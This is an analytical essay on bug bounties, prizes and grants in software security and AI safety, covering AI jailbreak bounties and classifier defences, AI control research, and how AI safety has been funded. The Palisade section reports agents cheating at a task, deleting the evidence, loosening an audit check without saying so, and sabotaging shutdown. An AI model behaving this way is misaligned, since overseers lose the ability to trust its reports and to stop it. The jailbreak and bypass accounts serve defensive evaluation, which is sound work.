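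Attackers can use these tools too. In the race model, if AI makes both attackers and defenders ten times as fast, an attacker is as likely as before to be first, but the attack comes ten times sooner. An outside report then saves fewer days, but each of those days is more dangerous. So far there is little sign that attackers exploit flaws found with AI more often than other flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, the security company VulnCheck attributed 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery in its report on the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, about the same rate as for other flaws.

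### Reports that wait for a fix

Many projects now have more reports than they can handle. By May, Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on them. He and the other maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July, which he called possibly their best decision in a long while. When a team is this overloaded, an extra paid report mostly lengthens the queue, and a false one can delay the fix for a serious flaw.

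AI can't yet clear the backlog of reported flaws by itself. In an August test by 1Password researchers, cited by TechRadar, about half of AI-written patches left at least one way to exploit the flaw. But the backlog may be worst in small volunteer projects. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, but the time from report to fix did not change noticeably.

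Platforms have responded by making it harder to take part. According to Oyama and colleagues, Immunefi limits new hunters to one report a day until they earn their first payment, Cantina takes a deposit that it keeps if a report is spam, and the Node.js project blocks newcomers with no track record. These rules also deter good hunters, but they don't affect attackers, who never use the platforms.

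Oyama and colleagues model this trade-off as a race between expert hunters and attackers. In their main example, stricter rules cut the number of experts from about 26 to 9. If reading reports costs the company nothing, its total costs rise by 9 percent, because attackers reach more flaws first. As reports become more expensive to process, stricter rules save more money, until the savings outweigh the extra damage. Companies with the most to lose from an attack need the largest savings to benefit from stricter rules.

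The model probably overstates the harm of strict rules. In the model, the number of reports depends on how hard the experts search, so the workload falls only if experts are lost. In practice, much of the workload comes from people who are unlikely to find anything, and a good rule would mostly stop them.

Google has instead changed what it pays for. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Google cut Chrome's rewards in April, said it would prioritize kinds of flaw that automated tools still find difficult, and raised the top Android reward to $1.5 million. SecurityWeek reports that Google still expects to pay out more in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025. Paying less for flaws that anyone with an AI tool will soon report, and more for ones that few people can find, should save more time per dollar. Google will have to keep revising its list because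 the tools are still improving.

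## What have bounties on AI models added?

AI companies now also run bounties for flaws in how their models behave. Unlike with most software bugs, engineers can rarely trace these flaws to particular lines of code, reproduce them with the right input, or remove them with a patch.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same input may get past its safeguards on one try and fail on the next. A report therefore has to show how often the flaw appears. For example, OpenAI's public safety bounty covers text that hijacks a user's AI agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. The rule keeps staff from spending time on flukes, but it also excludes less reliable attacks that could still succeed for someone who can try a thousand times.

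Success is also a matter of degree, so two people who agree on what a model wrote can still disagree about whether the safeguard failed. When Anthropic tested a safeguard with eight questions about chemical weapons, an automated grader compared each answer an attacker obtained with an unprotected model's answers. On seven of the questions, the attackers' passing answers were less detailed on average than the unprotected model's, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Anthropic thinks this is largely because attackers moved on as soon as an answer passed.

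Jailbreaks also tend to carry over between models. In the same report, Anthropic says that many publicly known jailbreaks could get past the trained refusals of most AI models at the time. One company's fix doesn't protect other companies' models, and it may not fully protect its own. Engineers usually train the model, or a separate filter, on examples of the attack, which makes the attack less likely to succeed but can also make the system refuse harmless requests more often.

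These differences affected the early bounties. When OpenAI launched its security bounty in 2023, it asked researchers to report model safety issues through a separate form, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

### Anthropic's search for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's bounty is the best documented. Since August 2024 it has offered money through HackerOne for universal jailbreaks that get past its *constitutional classifiers*. These AI models check users' requests and the main model's answers, and block dangerous material. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, compared seven AI developers and listed only Anthropic as having a bounty for universal jailbreaks.

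Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) lists four aims for the programme: to find universal jailbreaks, to keep assessing the safeguards, to test whether Anthropic's monitoring detects attacks, and to give people one legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public. It doesn't list developing better defences as an aim, although the findings could lead to them.

| Round | Top reward | Published effort | Universal jailbreaks found |
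|---|---|---|---|
| From August 2024, unreleased prototype | $15,000 | 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours | None |
| February 2025, public demo | $20,000 | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours | One, and one borderline case |
| May 2025, before the release of Claude Opus 4 | $25,000 | No figures | No separate count |
| Ongoing programme, terms of March 2026 | $35,000 | No figures | No figures |
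| Before the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 | No figure | Over 1,000 hours | None |

The figures for the first two rounds come mostly from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The first round's prototype was impractical for ordinary use because it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. Its clean record is therefore weak evidence about the security of the lighter systems Anthropic later released.

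The February demo opened without prize money. Two days later, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed until the sixth day. Four entrants eventually did, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total, including rewards for two who had won neither prize. Each needed an estimated 33 hours or more of work. The timing doesn't show whether the money made a difference, because someone who started when Anthropic announced it could have finished on about the sixth day, but so could someone who started on the first day and worked fewer hours a day.

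Anthropic calculates that its later top reward, $26,000 for a jailbreak that takes a skilled person 50 hours, pays $520 an hour, but this is only true for someone who is certain to succeed. In the February demo, participants earned an average of about $15 an hour ($55,000 for 3,700 hours). Most of them probably had other reasons to take part or overestimated their chances. Anthropic got a lot of testing for far less than expert contractors would charge.

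The published hours also help interpret the rounds in which nobody succeeded. If people find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, as in the demo, a 1,000-hour test will find none about 76 percent of the time. So the failure to find one before the Fable 5 launch, reported in ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*, is weak evidence that the model's safeguards were harder to break than those of early 2025. At that rate, even the 3,000-hour first round would have found none 44 percent of the time. These calculations treat every hour as equal, although testers differ greatly in skill and the 2026 testers probably had better AI tools.

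Anthropic's case for releasing its models relies partly on a race like the one in the simple model. An attacker can use a private jailbreak for long only if they find it well before any bounty hunter, other tester or person who posts jailbreaks online does, which Anthropic considers unlikely. But the argument depends on how many skilled people are searching, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have published that number for the ongoing programme.

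### From a report to a better defence

The clearest benefit of the first bounty was the collection of participants' attacks, which Anthropic kept and used to test later classifiers. Of the attacks that had extracted at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer, the old prototype blocked 93.1 percent and the system Anthropic was preparing to release blocked 98.3 percent. The share getting through fell by about three quarters.

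Anthropic also tested how well it could respond to new attacks. It split about 16,000 prompts from the first bounty into an earlier and a later half. Language models wrote variations on the earlier attacks, and Anthropic trained a classifier on these. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. This is a good result, but both halves came from the same contest, so many of the later attacks were probably very similar to the earlier ones. The false alarm rate on a set of difficult biology questions also rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent.

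Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying one could take days. Anthropic expected to handle many jailbreaks within 1 to 10 days, but to need weeks or months for those that required a new kind of defence. If those estimates are right, a report that arrives a month sooner can often bring the fix forward by nearly a month. This is an advantage over the volunteer software projects where reports wait in a long queue.

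Bounty reports are much harder to link to specific fixes. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic said that its bounty and other testing had revealed several jailbreaking methods and that it had effective remedies for them. It didn't say which methods the bounty had revealed. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* credits the February participants with helping to strengthen Claude's protections, but doesn't name any change that followed. HackerOne also has a commercial interest in the success of such challenges.

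A better technique followed within a year. The original classifiers judged a user's request and the model's answer separately, which attackers could exploit. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a replacement that judges each answer together with the request that produced it. This cut successful jailbreak attempts by more than half but increased computation by 50 percent. To reduce the computation needed, Anthropic added a *probe*, a small component that reads the main model's internal activity and sends only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifiers. The complete system adds about 1 percent to computation, compared with 23.7 percent for the original, and refuses 0.05 percent of harmless requests. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the new defences and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

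The redesign addressed at least one kind of weakness that participants exposed in the February demo. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank the testers and HackerOne, but also the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, and the research organisation FAR.AI. Hoagy Cunningham, one of the ELK entrants, led the work on the probe method.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers developed a universal jailbreak that led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of only patching the flaw. This is the clearest published example of a single finding leading to a better defence, and it didn't come from a bounty. Anthropic doesn't say whether that restructuring produced the design it published in January 2026.

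Unlike bounty hunters, the government testers also had unprotected models, design documents, the classifiers' scores and daily talks with Anthropic during critical phases. Bounty hunters might have done as well with the same access. Anthropic considers bounties and expert teams complementary, with bounties bringing in many varied reports and expert teams finding subtler flaws. But the government testers also found weaknesses of the kinds seen in the February demo. Without the bounty, Anthropic would probably still have redesigned its classifiers, though with less data to test them on and perhaps somewhat later.

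### A flaw that wasn't universal

The fix with the clearest timeline began with researchers at Amazon. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the researchers found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

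The bypass was narrow, so a bounty that pays only for universal jailbreaks could easily miss it, even with many more hours of testing. After the incident, Anthropic opened a separate HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. The programme may lead outsiders to report such flaws before they cause another suspension.

The fix may not have prevented much harm. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. In July, Anthropic proposed a severity scale on which a jailbreak scores zero if it gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw found in widely used software in 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before anyone else would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every security scanner already detects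 the flaw.

Unusually, a bounty that used this scale would pay according to counterfactual harm. But it would not show whether company staff would have found the same jailbreak a few days later.

Paid outsiders also face more competition from automated testing. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes stress tests of the next version's cybersecurity safeguards. It mentions two outside organisations and automated tests by the company Gray Swan, but no bounty results. The tests found no jailbreak of critical severity.

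### OpenAI's two bounties

OpenAI runs a private bounty for biological risks and a public one for other kinds of abuse. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) took applications from 23 April to 22 June and offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that produced answers to all five test questions. Only jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app counted. On 9 July, OpenAI made the programme ongoing, with GPT-5.6 as its next target, and raised the reward to $50,000. Participants still have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

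OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many people took part or whether anybody won. It may have raised the reward because $25,000 attracted too little effort, or because it now considers such a jailbreak more dangerous. If Google's experience applies here, doubling a reward brings in only about a fifth more flaws overall, though perhaps many more of the most serious ones.

The public programme, announced on 25 March 2026, covers harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways to evade account restrictions. It excludes jailbreaks. In June, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised its record. By the essay's count, OpenAI had rewarded only six vulnerabilities since July 2025, and the average payment was the minimum of $250 over the previous three months.

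The six rewards belong to the public programme, so they are not evidence about the biology bounty. They also probably cover about three months rather than eleven. DIGIT reported two rewards, averaging $500, within days of the March launch. The July 2025 date may come from an earlier private campaign, since OpenAI says it had already run some, including one on ChatGPT Agent.

If both sets of figures are right, the $250 average must describe only some of the later rewards, because two rewards averaging $500 and four of at least $250 would average at least $333. If the last four rewards were all $250, the programme had paid about $2,000 in total.

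That is still very little. The safety bounty was rewarding about two flaws a month, while OpenAI's older security bounty had averaged about 12.

According to the essay, strong safeguards are the most likely explanation for the few payouts. Anthropic's February demo supports this somewhat, because 339 people passed the first level but only four passed all eight. But the demo tested jailbreaks, which OpenAI's public bounty excludes, so it is only indirect evidence that OpenAI's agents are hard to hijack.

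Weak incentives could also explain the low number. A flaw that takes 50 hours to find and earns $250 pays $5 an hour. The rule that a hijacking must work half the time also excludes some dangerous flaws. The essay adds that few people may know about the programme, or that OpenAI may be defining valid reports narrowly to save money. To choose between these explanations, outsiders would need to know how many people searched, for how long, and why OpenAI rejected their reports. The essay recommends that companies study whether their safety bounties help, because the benefit may be negligible.

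### Contests with public findings

OpenAI also ran an open contest in 2025 on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Entrants looked for flaws in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Durner, who presented at the closing workshop, reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that the contest drew more than 600 submissions and that fifteen teams presented their work at the workshop.

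In Durner's favourite entry, the team studied the model's internal activity to find out why their attack worked, published the code, and found that the result carried over to o4-mini, another OpenAI model. Such an explanation is more useful to other researchers than another successful attack, because they can look for the same weakness elsewhere and try to remove it. However, Durner doesn't mention any defence that came out of the contest.

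Palisade Research paid people to find a different kind of flaw, in which AI agents pursue unintended or unsafe goals without an attacker's help. Its bounty ran from 5 August to 9 September 2025 and received 295 submissions. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes how each entrant supplied a prompt and a sealed software environment, in which Palisade ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3. A language model screened the records, and people chose the winners. Palisade made nine awards totalling $3,750: one of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250.

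In the top entry, Palisade's agent was supposed to solve a puzzle by hand but wrote a program to do it. When the puzzle's software detected the cheating, the agent tried to delete the file that recorded it. In another winning entry, an agent auditing financial transactions loosened the definition of a suspicious transaction after its audit failed a check. It didn't mention this when asked how it had done the task.

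Researchers already knew that agents could behave like this. Turtayev and colleagues cite earlier work in which models cheated at chess and o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it. The bounty mostly added new scenarios, partly because Palisade wanted examples that would make the public more aware of AI risks. "Viral potential" was one of its eight criteria.

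The awards also don't show how often agents misbehave. Entrants could revise a scenario until it met the criteria, some winning prompts contained suggestive wording, and Palisade didn't test variations. But Palisade published the submissions, so other researchers can run them many times, change the wording and try newer models. The collection is useful for $3,750 in prizes, even if developers' own testers would have found most of the same kinds of behaviour.

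### Who can use the findings?

Findings from the private bounties are much harder for outsiders to use. Anthropic lets participants say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to describe a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed, or to discuss the safeguards and test questions. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement for the GPT-5.5 biology bounty covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

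Some secrecy is reasonable because a jailbreak that extracts information about biological weapons could help attackers. Such a jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so one company's fix wouldn't make it safe to publish. But secrecy can also keep the other companies from learning about the flaw. Suppose a hunter finds a jailbreak in March that works on four companies' models, and the company that pays for the report fixes the flaw in a week. If that company doesn't warn the other three and they find the flaw themselves in September, the bounty has saved them no time.

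Academics can't test a new defence on attacks they never see, and bounty hunters may spend weeks repeating one another's failed attacks. Researchers also can't count how often two people report the same jailbreak, though they can for flaws in Chromium and Firefox.

Anthropic shares some of what it learns. It published the design of its classifiers, and after the Fable 5 incident it promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and give it new safeguards to test. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to judge severity. Its bounty terms let it publish the data that participants submit, so it could release more. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published, for even one bounty report, when it arrived, when the fix went live, and whether staff or government testers already knew about the flaw.

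## Does funding researchers in advance save more time than a prize?

Suppose five equally good teams could each spend a year trying to build the sabotage monitor, at a cost of $100,000 per team. Three already have salaries and will do the work anyway, but the other two need money. Each team has a one in five chance of being first, so the prize must be at least $500,000 for the two unpaid teams to expect to cover their costs. Three times out of five, the prize would go to a team that didn't need it. A funder who knew which two teams needed money could pay them in advance for $200,000 and save just as much time.

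Grant-makers rarely know who is good or who would find the money elsewhere, so they have to guess. OscarD argues that prizes work well when nobody can predict the winner, and that applicants often know things about their own ability that they can't easily prove. But prizes favor people who already have a salary, because they give up the least income by entering. This is probably one reason established researchers won so much of the money in the alignment contests. Each of the two unpaid teams would lose a year's pay four times out of five, and many researchers are too poor or too cautious to take that risk.

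So advance funding should save more time than a prize when good researchers can't work without it, but it should save little time when they would have found other support. Three studies of grants help show how common each case is.

### What grants add

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, examined all applications for the standard research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1980 to 2000. The NIH mostly funds the applications that reviewers score best, until the money runs out. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are therefore similar, and the difference in how much they later publish is a good estimate of the grant's effect. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent.

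If a grant sped up all of a scientist's work evenly by 7 percent, a result due in two years would arrive about seven weeks sooner. Jacob and Lefgren explain the small effect by saying that scientists who miss out on one grant usually get another. The estimate could therefore be too low for a funder who brings new money into a field. When a rejected applicant gets a foundation's money instead, someone else goes without it, and the comparison leaves out the work that person would have done.

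Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, studied a form of funding closer to patronage. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appoints biologists for about five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change direction whenever they like. NIH grants typically last three to five years and pay for a specified project. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with winners of early-career awards who still depended on NIH grants. They gave more weight to the award winners who most resembled the appointees.

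The appointees published 39 percent more papers than the comparison group and nearly twice as many that ranked in the top 1 percent by citations. They also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before. These extra failures suggest that they took more risks, which would be harder to explain if the institute had only picked rising stars. Still, Azoulay and colleagues had no list of runners-up, so some of the difference may come from the institute choosing better scientists. The appointees also had generous budgets and didn't publish more papers per dollar.

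The two groups performed about equally well for three years after the appointments, and the appointees pulled ahead only after four or five. A programme like that would not help a funder who needs a monitor by next June. For a problem with a more distant deadline, doubling the rate of top papers would roughly halve the average wait for the next one. AI experiments are often much faster than biological ones, so the delay might be shorter in AI safety, but a researcher who changes direction still needs time to learn the new subject.

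The third study, *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017), is about new companies. It compared applicants to a US Department of Energy programme for small firms. Officials ranked the firms in each competition without knowing how many would win, and a separate office then set the number of awards. Firms just above the cutoff should therefore have been much like those just below it.

*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), an earlier draft of the same study, reports that a $150,000 grant raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent. More than two thirds of the effect came within two years, so at least six more firms in every hundred had found investors by then. The gap continued to widen after that, whereas the losing firms would have caught up if the grants had only brought investment forward. Without the grant, some firms probably would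 not have gone ahead with the technology at all.

The grants seem to have worked by paying for prototypes. Oscilla Power, which was developing a way to generate electricity from ocean waves, won a grant in May 2011 to test its design and raised $1.6 million from investors that November. Its chief executive said the tests had helped, but didn't think the award itself impressed anyone. That fits Howell's finding that the officials' rankings didn't predict which firms would succeed, so investors had little reason to treat an award as an endorsement.

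Later and larger grants did much less per dollar. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell 2019) estimates that the first grant raised a firm's citation-weighted patents by about 250 percent, but that the effect shrank by 20 percent for each award the firm had already won. The follow-on grant of up to $1 million had no measurable effect on jobs, revenue or wages. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* reports that almost 40 percent of first-stage winners never applied for the follow-on grant, and that these were disproportionately firms that had already attracted venture capital.

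None of the three studies measures a speed-up directly, because venture capital and patent counts don't show when an invention was made. Together, though, they suggest that grants help most when the recipient has few other options. In AI safety, a grant would then help a newcomer with a promising idea and no employer more than it would help a professor with several grants or an engineer whom any AI company would hire.

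Grant applicants also spend time on applications that may fail. In the energy programme, an application could take one or two employees two months, and each competition had about ten applicants for every 1.7 awards. If every firm spent that long, applicants together spent between 12 and 23 person-months for each grant awarded. That is still much less work than a contest requires when every entrant must submit a finished result.

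A researcher who loses a grant and finds other money may end up doing different work. In a study described by NBER, academics whose federal funding fell published fewer papers, particularly basic and highly cited ones, but were twice as likely to be named on a patent, partly because they had moved to private funders who wanted control of the results. Similarly, an alignment researcher who fails to get a grant and joins an AI company may still do good work, but people outside the company might not see it for some time.

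### Did private patrons change when the field developed?

For most of its history, AI safety depended on a few rich donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was supporting the Machine Intelligence Research Institute by the early 2010s. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which awarded about $7 million to 37 projects that summer. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna gave the institute $1 million, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Through Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, they became the field's largest funders years before any government had an AI safety institute.

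Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* refers to "the compounding value of early bets". As a funder, Coefficient Giving has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and several of the early bets look less decisive when the dates are compared.

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy announced about $5.6 million for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell was setting up at Berkeley. That June, Russell and his colleagues had posted a paper on one of their best-known ideas. It treats alignment as a game in which a machine has to learn a person's goals while helping to achieve them. The grant can't have sped up that paper. It more likely made a difference through the students who joined the centre afterwards, some of whom would otherwise have studied another part of AI.

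The $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017 probably sped up research even less. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers posted their first major paper on learning from human feedback in June, three months after the grant, so they must have been well into the work when it was made. OpenAI's founders and backers had also announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted influence over how OpenAI approached safety, and its chief executive joined OpenAI's board.

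Anthropic's first funding round is harder to judge. Moskovitz took part in the $124 million round in 2021, "before it was obvious that these [AI] labs would make money", as Tuna told Forbes India. Anthropic raised another $580 million less than a year later, but that is weak evidence that other investors would soon have replaced the early ones. Most of the second round came from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and he was also a donor with an interest in AI safety. The later investors could also see a working company, which the first $124 million had paid for. Without donors who cared about safety, Anthropic might well have started later or smaller. But a later start would have delayed its commercial models as well as its safety research, so it isn't clear that it would have been bad for safety.

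Open Philanthropy's funding of Redwood Research is probably the best example of a patron speeding up a safety technique. It gave the nonprofit roughly $20 million in 2021 and 2022. Redwood first tried to train a language model never to describe injuries, then worked on interpretability, and largely moved on from both. In December 2023 its researchers published a paper on *AI control*, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. One of their methods has a weaker but trusted model check the stronger model's work, much like the sabotage monitor.

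Few people were working on this problem at the time, and company teams and the UK's AI Security Institute later took it up. A prize would have been a poor substitute for advance funding, because nobody had defined the problem well enough to set a goal, and a contest for Redwood's original goal would have kept it working on the wrong thing. Redwood also had to pay salaries for more than two years before it had the result. Its staff could have found jobs at AI companies and might have developed similar ideas there, so it is uncertain how much time the funding saved, but it could plausibly be a year or more.

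According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Coefficient Giving still funds Redwood, with a $36 million grant. Most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026, and it encourages the groups it funds to budget for more computing and higher salaries. More computing can speed up the work of people already in the field. Higher salaries save time only if they attract people who would otherwise do something less useful.

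If Resolution recruits mostly from the AI Security Institute, universities and company safety teams, much of its $160 million grant will move research from one organisation to another. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, was already working on alignment with a public salary as the institute's chief scientist. The grant could still save time if those people work faster together or on more neglected problems. Resolution has also set aside a small part of the grant for alignment research elsewhere, which might reach people who have no salary yet.

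### The Alignment Project

Public and mixed funds have grown since 2023. The largest for alignment is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). It offers researchers between £50,000 and £1 million, plus computing power and expert advice. Its backers include the British, Canadian and Australian governments, charities, and AI companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

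The first 60 grants came on 20 February 2026, nearly seven months after applications opened, according to the British government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is quick for a new international fund but slow for a field where benchmarks can go out of date sooner. A contest announced in July could have had entrants working the same week, at least those who could afford to start without funding.

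OpenAI's contribution of £5.6 million, out of £27 million, is a useful case because what it added is unusually clear. OpenAI said the money would not affect how the institute chose projects and would only let it fund more of those it had already vetted, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The money paid for around 12 extra projects at the average grant of about £450,000. To find out how much time that saved, the institute could follow the applicants just above and below the cutoff, as Jacob and Lefgren did. If most of the rejected teams found other money within a few months, the extra grants saved little time.

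Some of the projects probably did need the fund. The fund covers fields such as economics, cryptography and computational complexity, where researchers have plenty of other subjects to work on and little reason to choose alignment. A cryptographer who spends a year on alignment because of a grant adds to alignment research, even if a university would have paid the same person to work on something else.

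The government promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute now tells applicants in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely that year, although it expects to offer other academic grants. Any researcher who planned around the second round has lost time, and people outside the field may be slower to prepare for the next one. The institute's smaller programme for protecting infrastructure and other social systems from AI risks awarded 20 grants of up to £200,000, according to *Strengthening AI Resilience*.

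AI companies' own charities may soon give far more. In 2024 the OpenAI Foundation gave about $7.6 million, including $950,000 for alignment research at Berkeley. It plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). That money also has to cover medical research, jobs and community programmes.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

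Bankman-Fried's charity, the FTX Future Fund, opened in February 2022 and hoped to give away at least $100 million that year. By the end of June it had committed $132 million to 262 grants and investments, many of them in AI safety. On 23 September it announced the AI Worldview Prize, which offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for essays that significantly changed its views on when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Entries were due by 23 December.

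FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, seven weeks after the announcement. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that it probably could not honour many of its commitments. Nobody won the prize, and anyone who had spent those seven weeks on an essay had worked without pay and had no contract to enforce.

Later that month, Open Philanthropy said it would run its own contest on the same questions. It accepted essays first published on or after 23 September, so people who had written for the Future Fund could still enter. But its largest prize was $50,000, and anyone who had started work because of the Future Fund's $1.5 million prize could no longer win that amount.

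Grantees who had already received and spent their money were better off, but even they risked having to repay it. The Alignment Research Center decided to return a $1.25 million grant because it believed the money belonged to FTX's customers. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several projects in the field, later agreed to repay about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. By contrast, Anthropic kept the $500 million that FTX had invested, because the bankruptcy estate could sell the shares.

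Other donors replaced some of the lost funding. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for help, and in the same month recommended about $5 million for the Center for AI Safety, which had received $6.5 million from FTX. It also paused many new commitments and raised its standards for grants, since the field now had much less money. A group that found a new funder may therefore have taken money that would otherwise have gone to another group. The same problem makes Jacob and Lefgren's estimate hard to apply to a whole field.

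Nobody seems to have tracked how much work the Future Fund's grantees abandoned or delayed. The closest evidence is research on NIH grants renewed more than 30 days late, which Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* discusses. In laboratories with only one major grant, the gap raised the share of staff who no longer had a job in the US by about 3 percentage points, a 40 percent increase. Many of them stopped publishing. If a month's delay can do that, some small groups that suddenly lost a major funder could easily have lost people they had spent years training.

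A fall in AI shares could still reduce several donors' budgets at once. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly a 26 percent stake in OpenAI, and Observer valued that stake at about $130 billion in March. Stan reported in September that the next wave of safety funding depended on two AI companies' stock market listings. OscarD recommends holding prize money in a reputable organisation with a very low risk of bankruptcy. That would have protected the AI Worldview Prize if the funder had handed over the cash in September.

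### Retroactive funding

*Retroactive funding* is meant to get money to researchers early without requiring the funder to predict who will succeed. The funder promises to judge work after it is finished and pay for what proves useful. An investor who believes the promise can pay a researcher now in return for a share of the later payment. If the funder doesn't find the work useful, the investor loses the money.

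An investor will pay the researcher much less in advance than the final reward. Suppose a monitor would earn $100,000 in two years, and the project has a one in five chance of success. An investor who wants a return of 50 percent a year would pay at most about $8,900 for the right to the whole reward. If there is also a 30 percent chance that the funder fails or changes its mind, that falls to about $6,200, which might pay for a few weeks of work on a project that needs a year. The promised reward would have to be about $1.6 million for the advance to cover the $100,000 cost of one of the teams in the first example.

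OscarD sees an advantage in paying late, because a donor whose investments are growing very quickly could eventually pay more than twice as much, and AI might by then help judge the work. This is a good argument for saving money, but the donor's delay doesn't save researchers any time. The donor and the investor would also often be investing in the same AI companies, so an investor who expects very high returns from AI shares will want at least as high a return for backing a researcher.

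Paul Christiano, who later funded the AI Alignment Prize, tried a simple version in 2015 with Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts. They offered small sums for "certificates of impact", which represented credit for good work already done. The programme was too small and temporary for many people to plan around, so it mostly tested whether buyers and sellers could agree on a price.

The largest trials come from cryptocurrency. Optimism, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, has paid for software and other work that benefited its users. Its first round gave $1 million to 58 projects in 2021, and its third, in early 2024, gave 30 million of its own tokens, worth roughly $100 million at the time, to 501 projects. Developers clearly noticed the money, but many of the projects also had users, investors or grants, so the number of recipients doesn't show how many began because they expected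 to be paid. Optimism later moved to narrower rounds with more standardized measures, partly because voters had struggled to compare hundreds of unrelated projects.

In 2023 the funding platform Manifund ran two trials closer to AI safety. In one, investors could back forecasting projects, hoping that the blogger Scott Alexander would later buy their shares with a pot of about $20,000. In the other, authors could sell shares in any prize they won in Open Philanthropy's essay contest. Both trials showed that people will trade such shares, but neither seems to have compared the projects with similar ones that had no investor. Essays also need little money in advance.

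Retroactive funding therefore has no record yet of producing an AI safety result sooner. A proper test would need a funder who sets money aside for several years and pays out on a known schedule, and research expensive enough that people can't start without an investor. The corrigibility prizes that Harms awards for existing work are a small step towards regular payment. They provide no money up front, so for now they can mainly influence people who already have time to do the research.

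## Which design choices help a prize bring work forward?

A sponsor chooses how much to pay, whom to pay and when, but not how many teams are already working on a problem. Economists have tested several of these choices in experiments, nearly all of which had a fixed deadline. Those experiments measured how much entrants did and how well, so any effect on the date of a result has to be inferred.

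### Money and prestige

A larger reward probably matters most to professionals choosing between similar paid jobs. When Google raised its bounties, reports of the most serious flaws rose sharply, but the number of newcomers hardly changed. Other people seem to care less about the amount. At the National Academies workshop, Roy Rosin of Penn Medicine, which had looked for innovations among its own staff, said that passion for the problem and access to time and resources motivated them more than prize money did.

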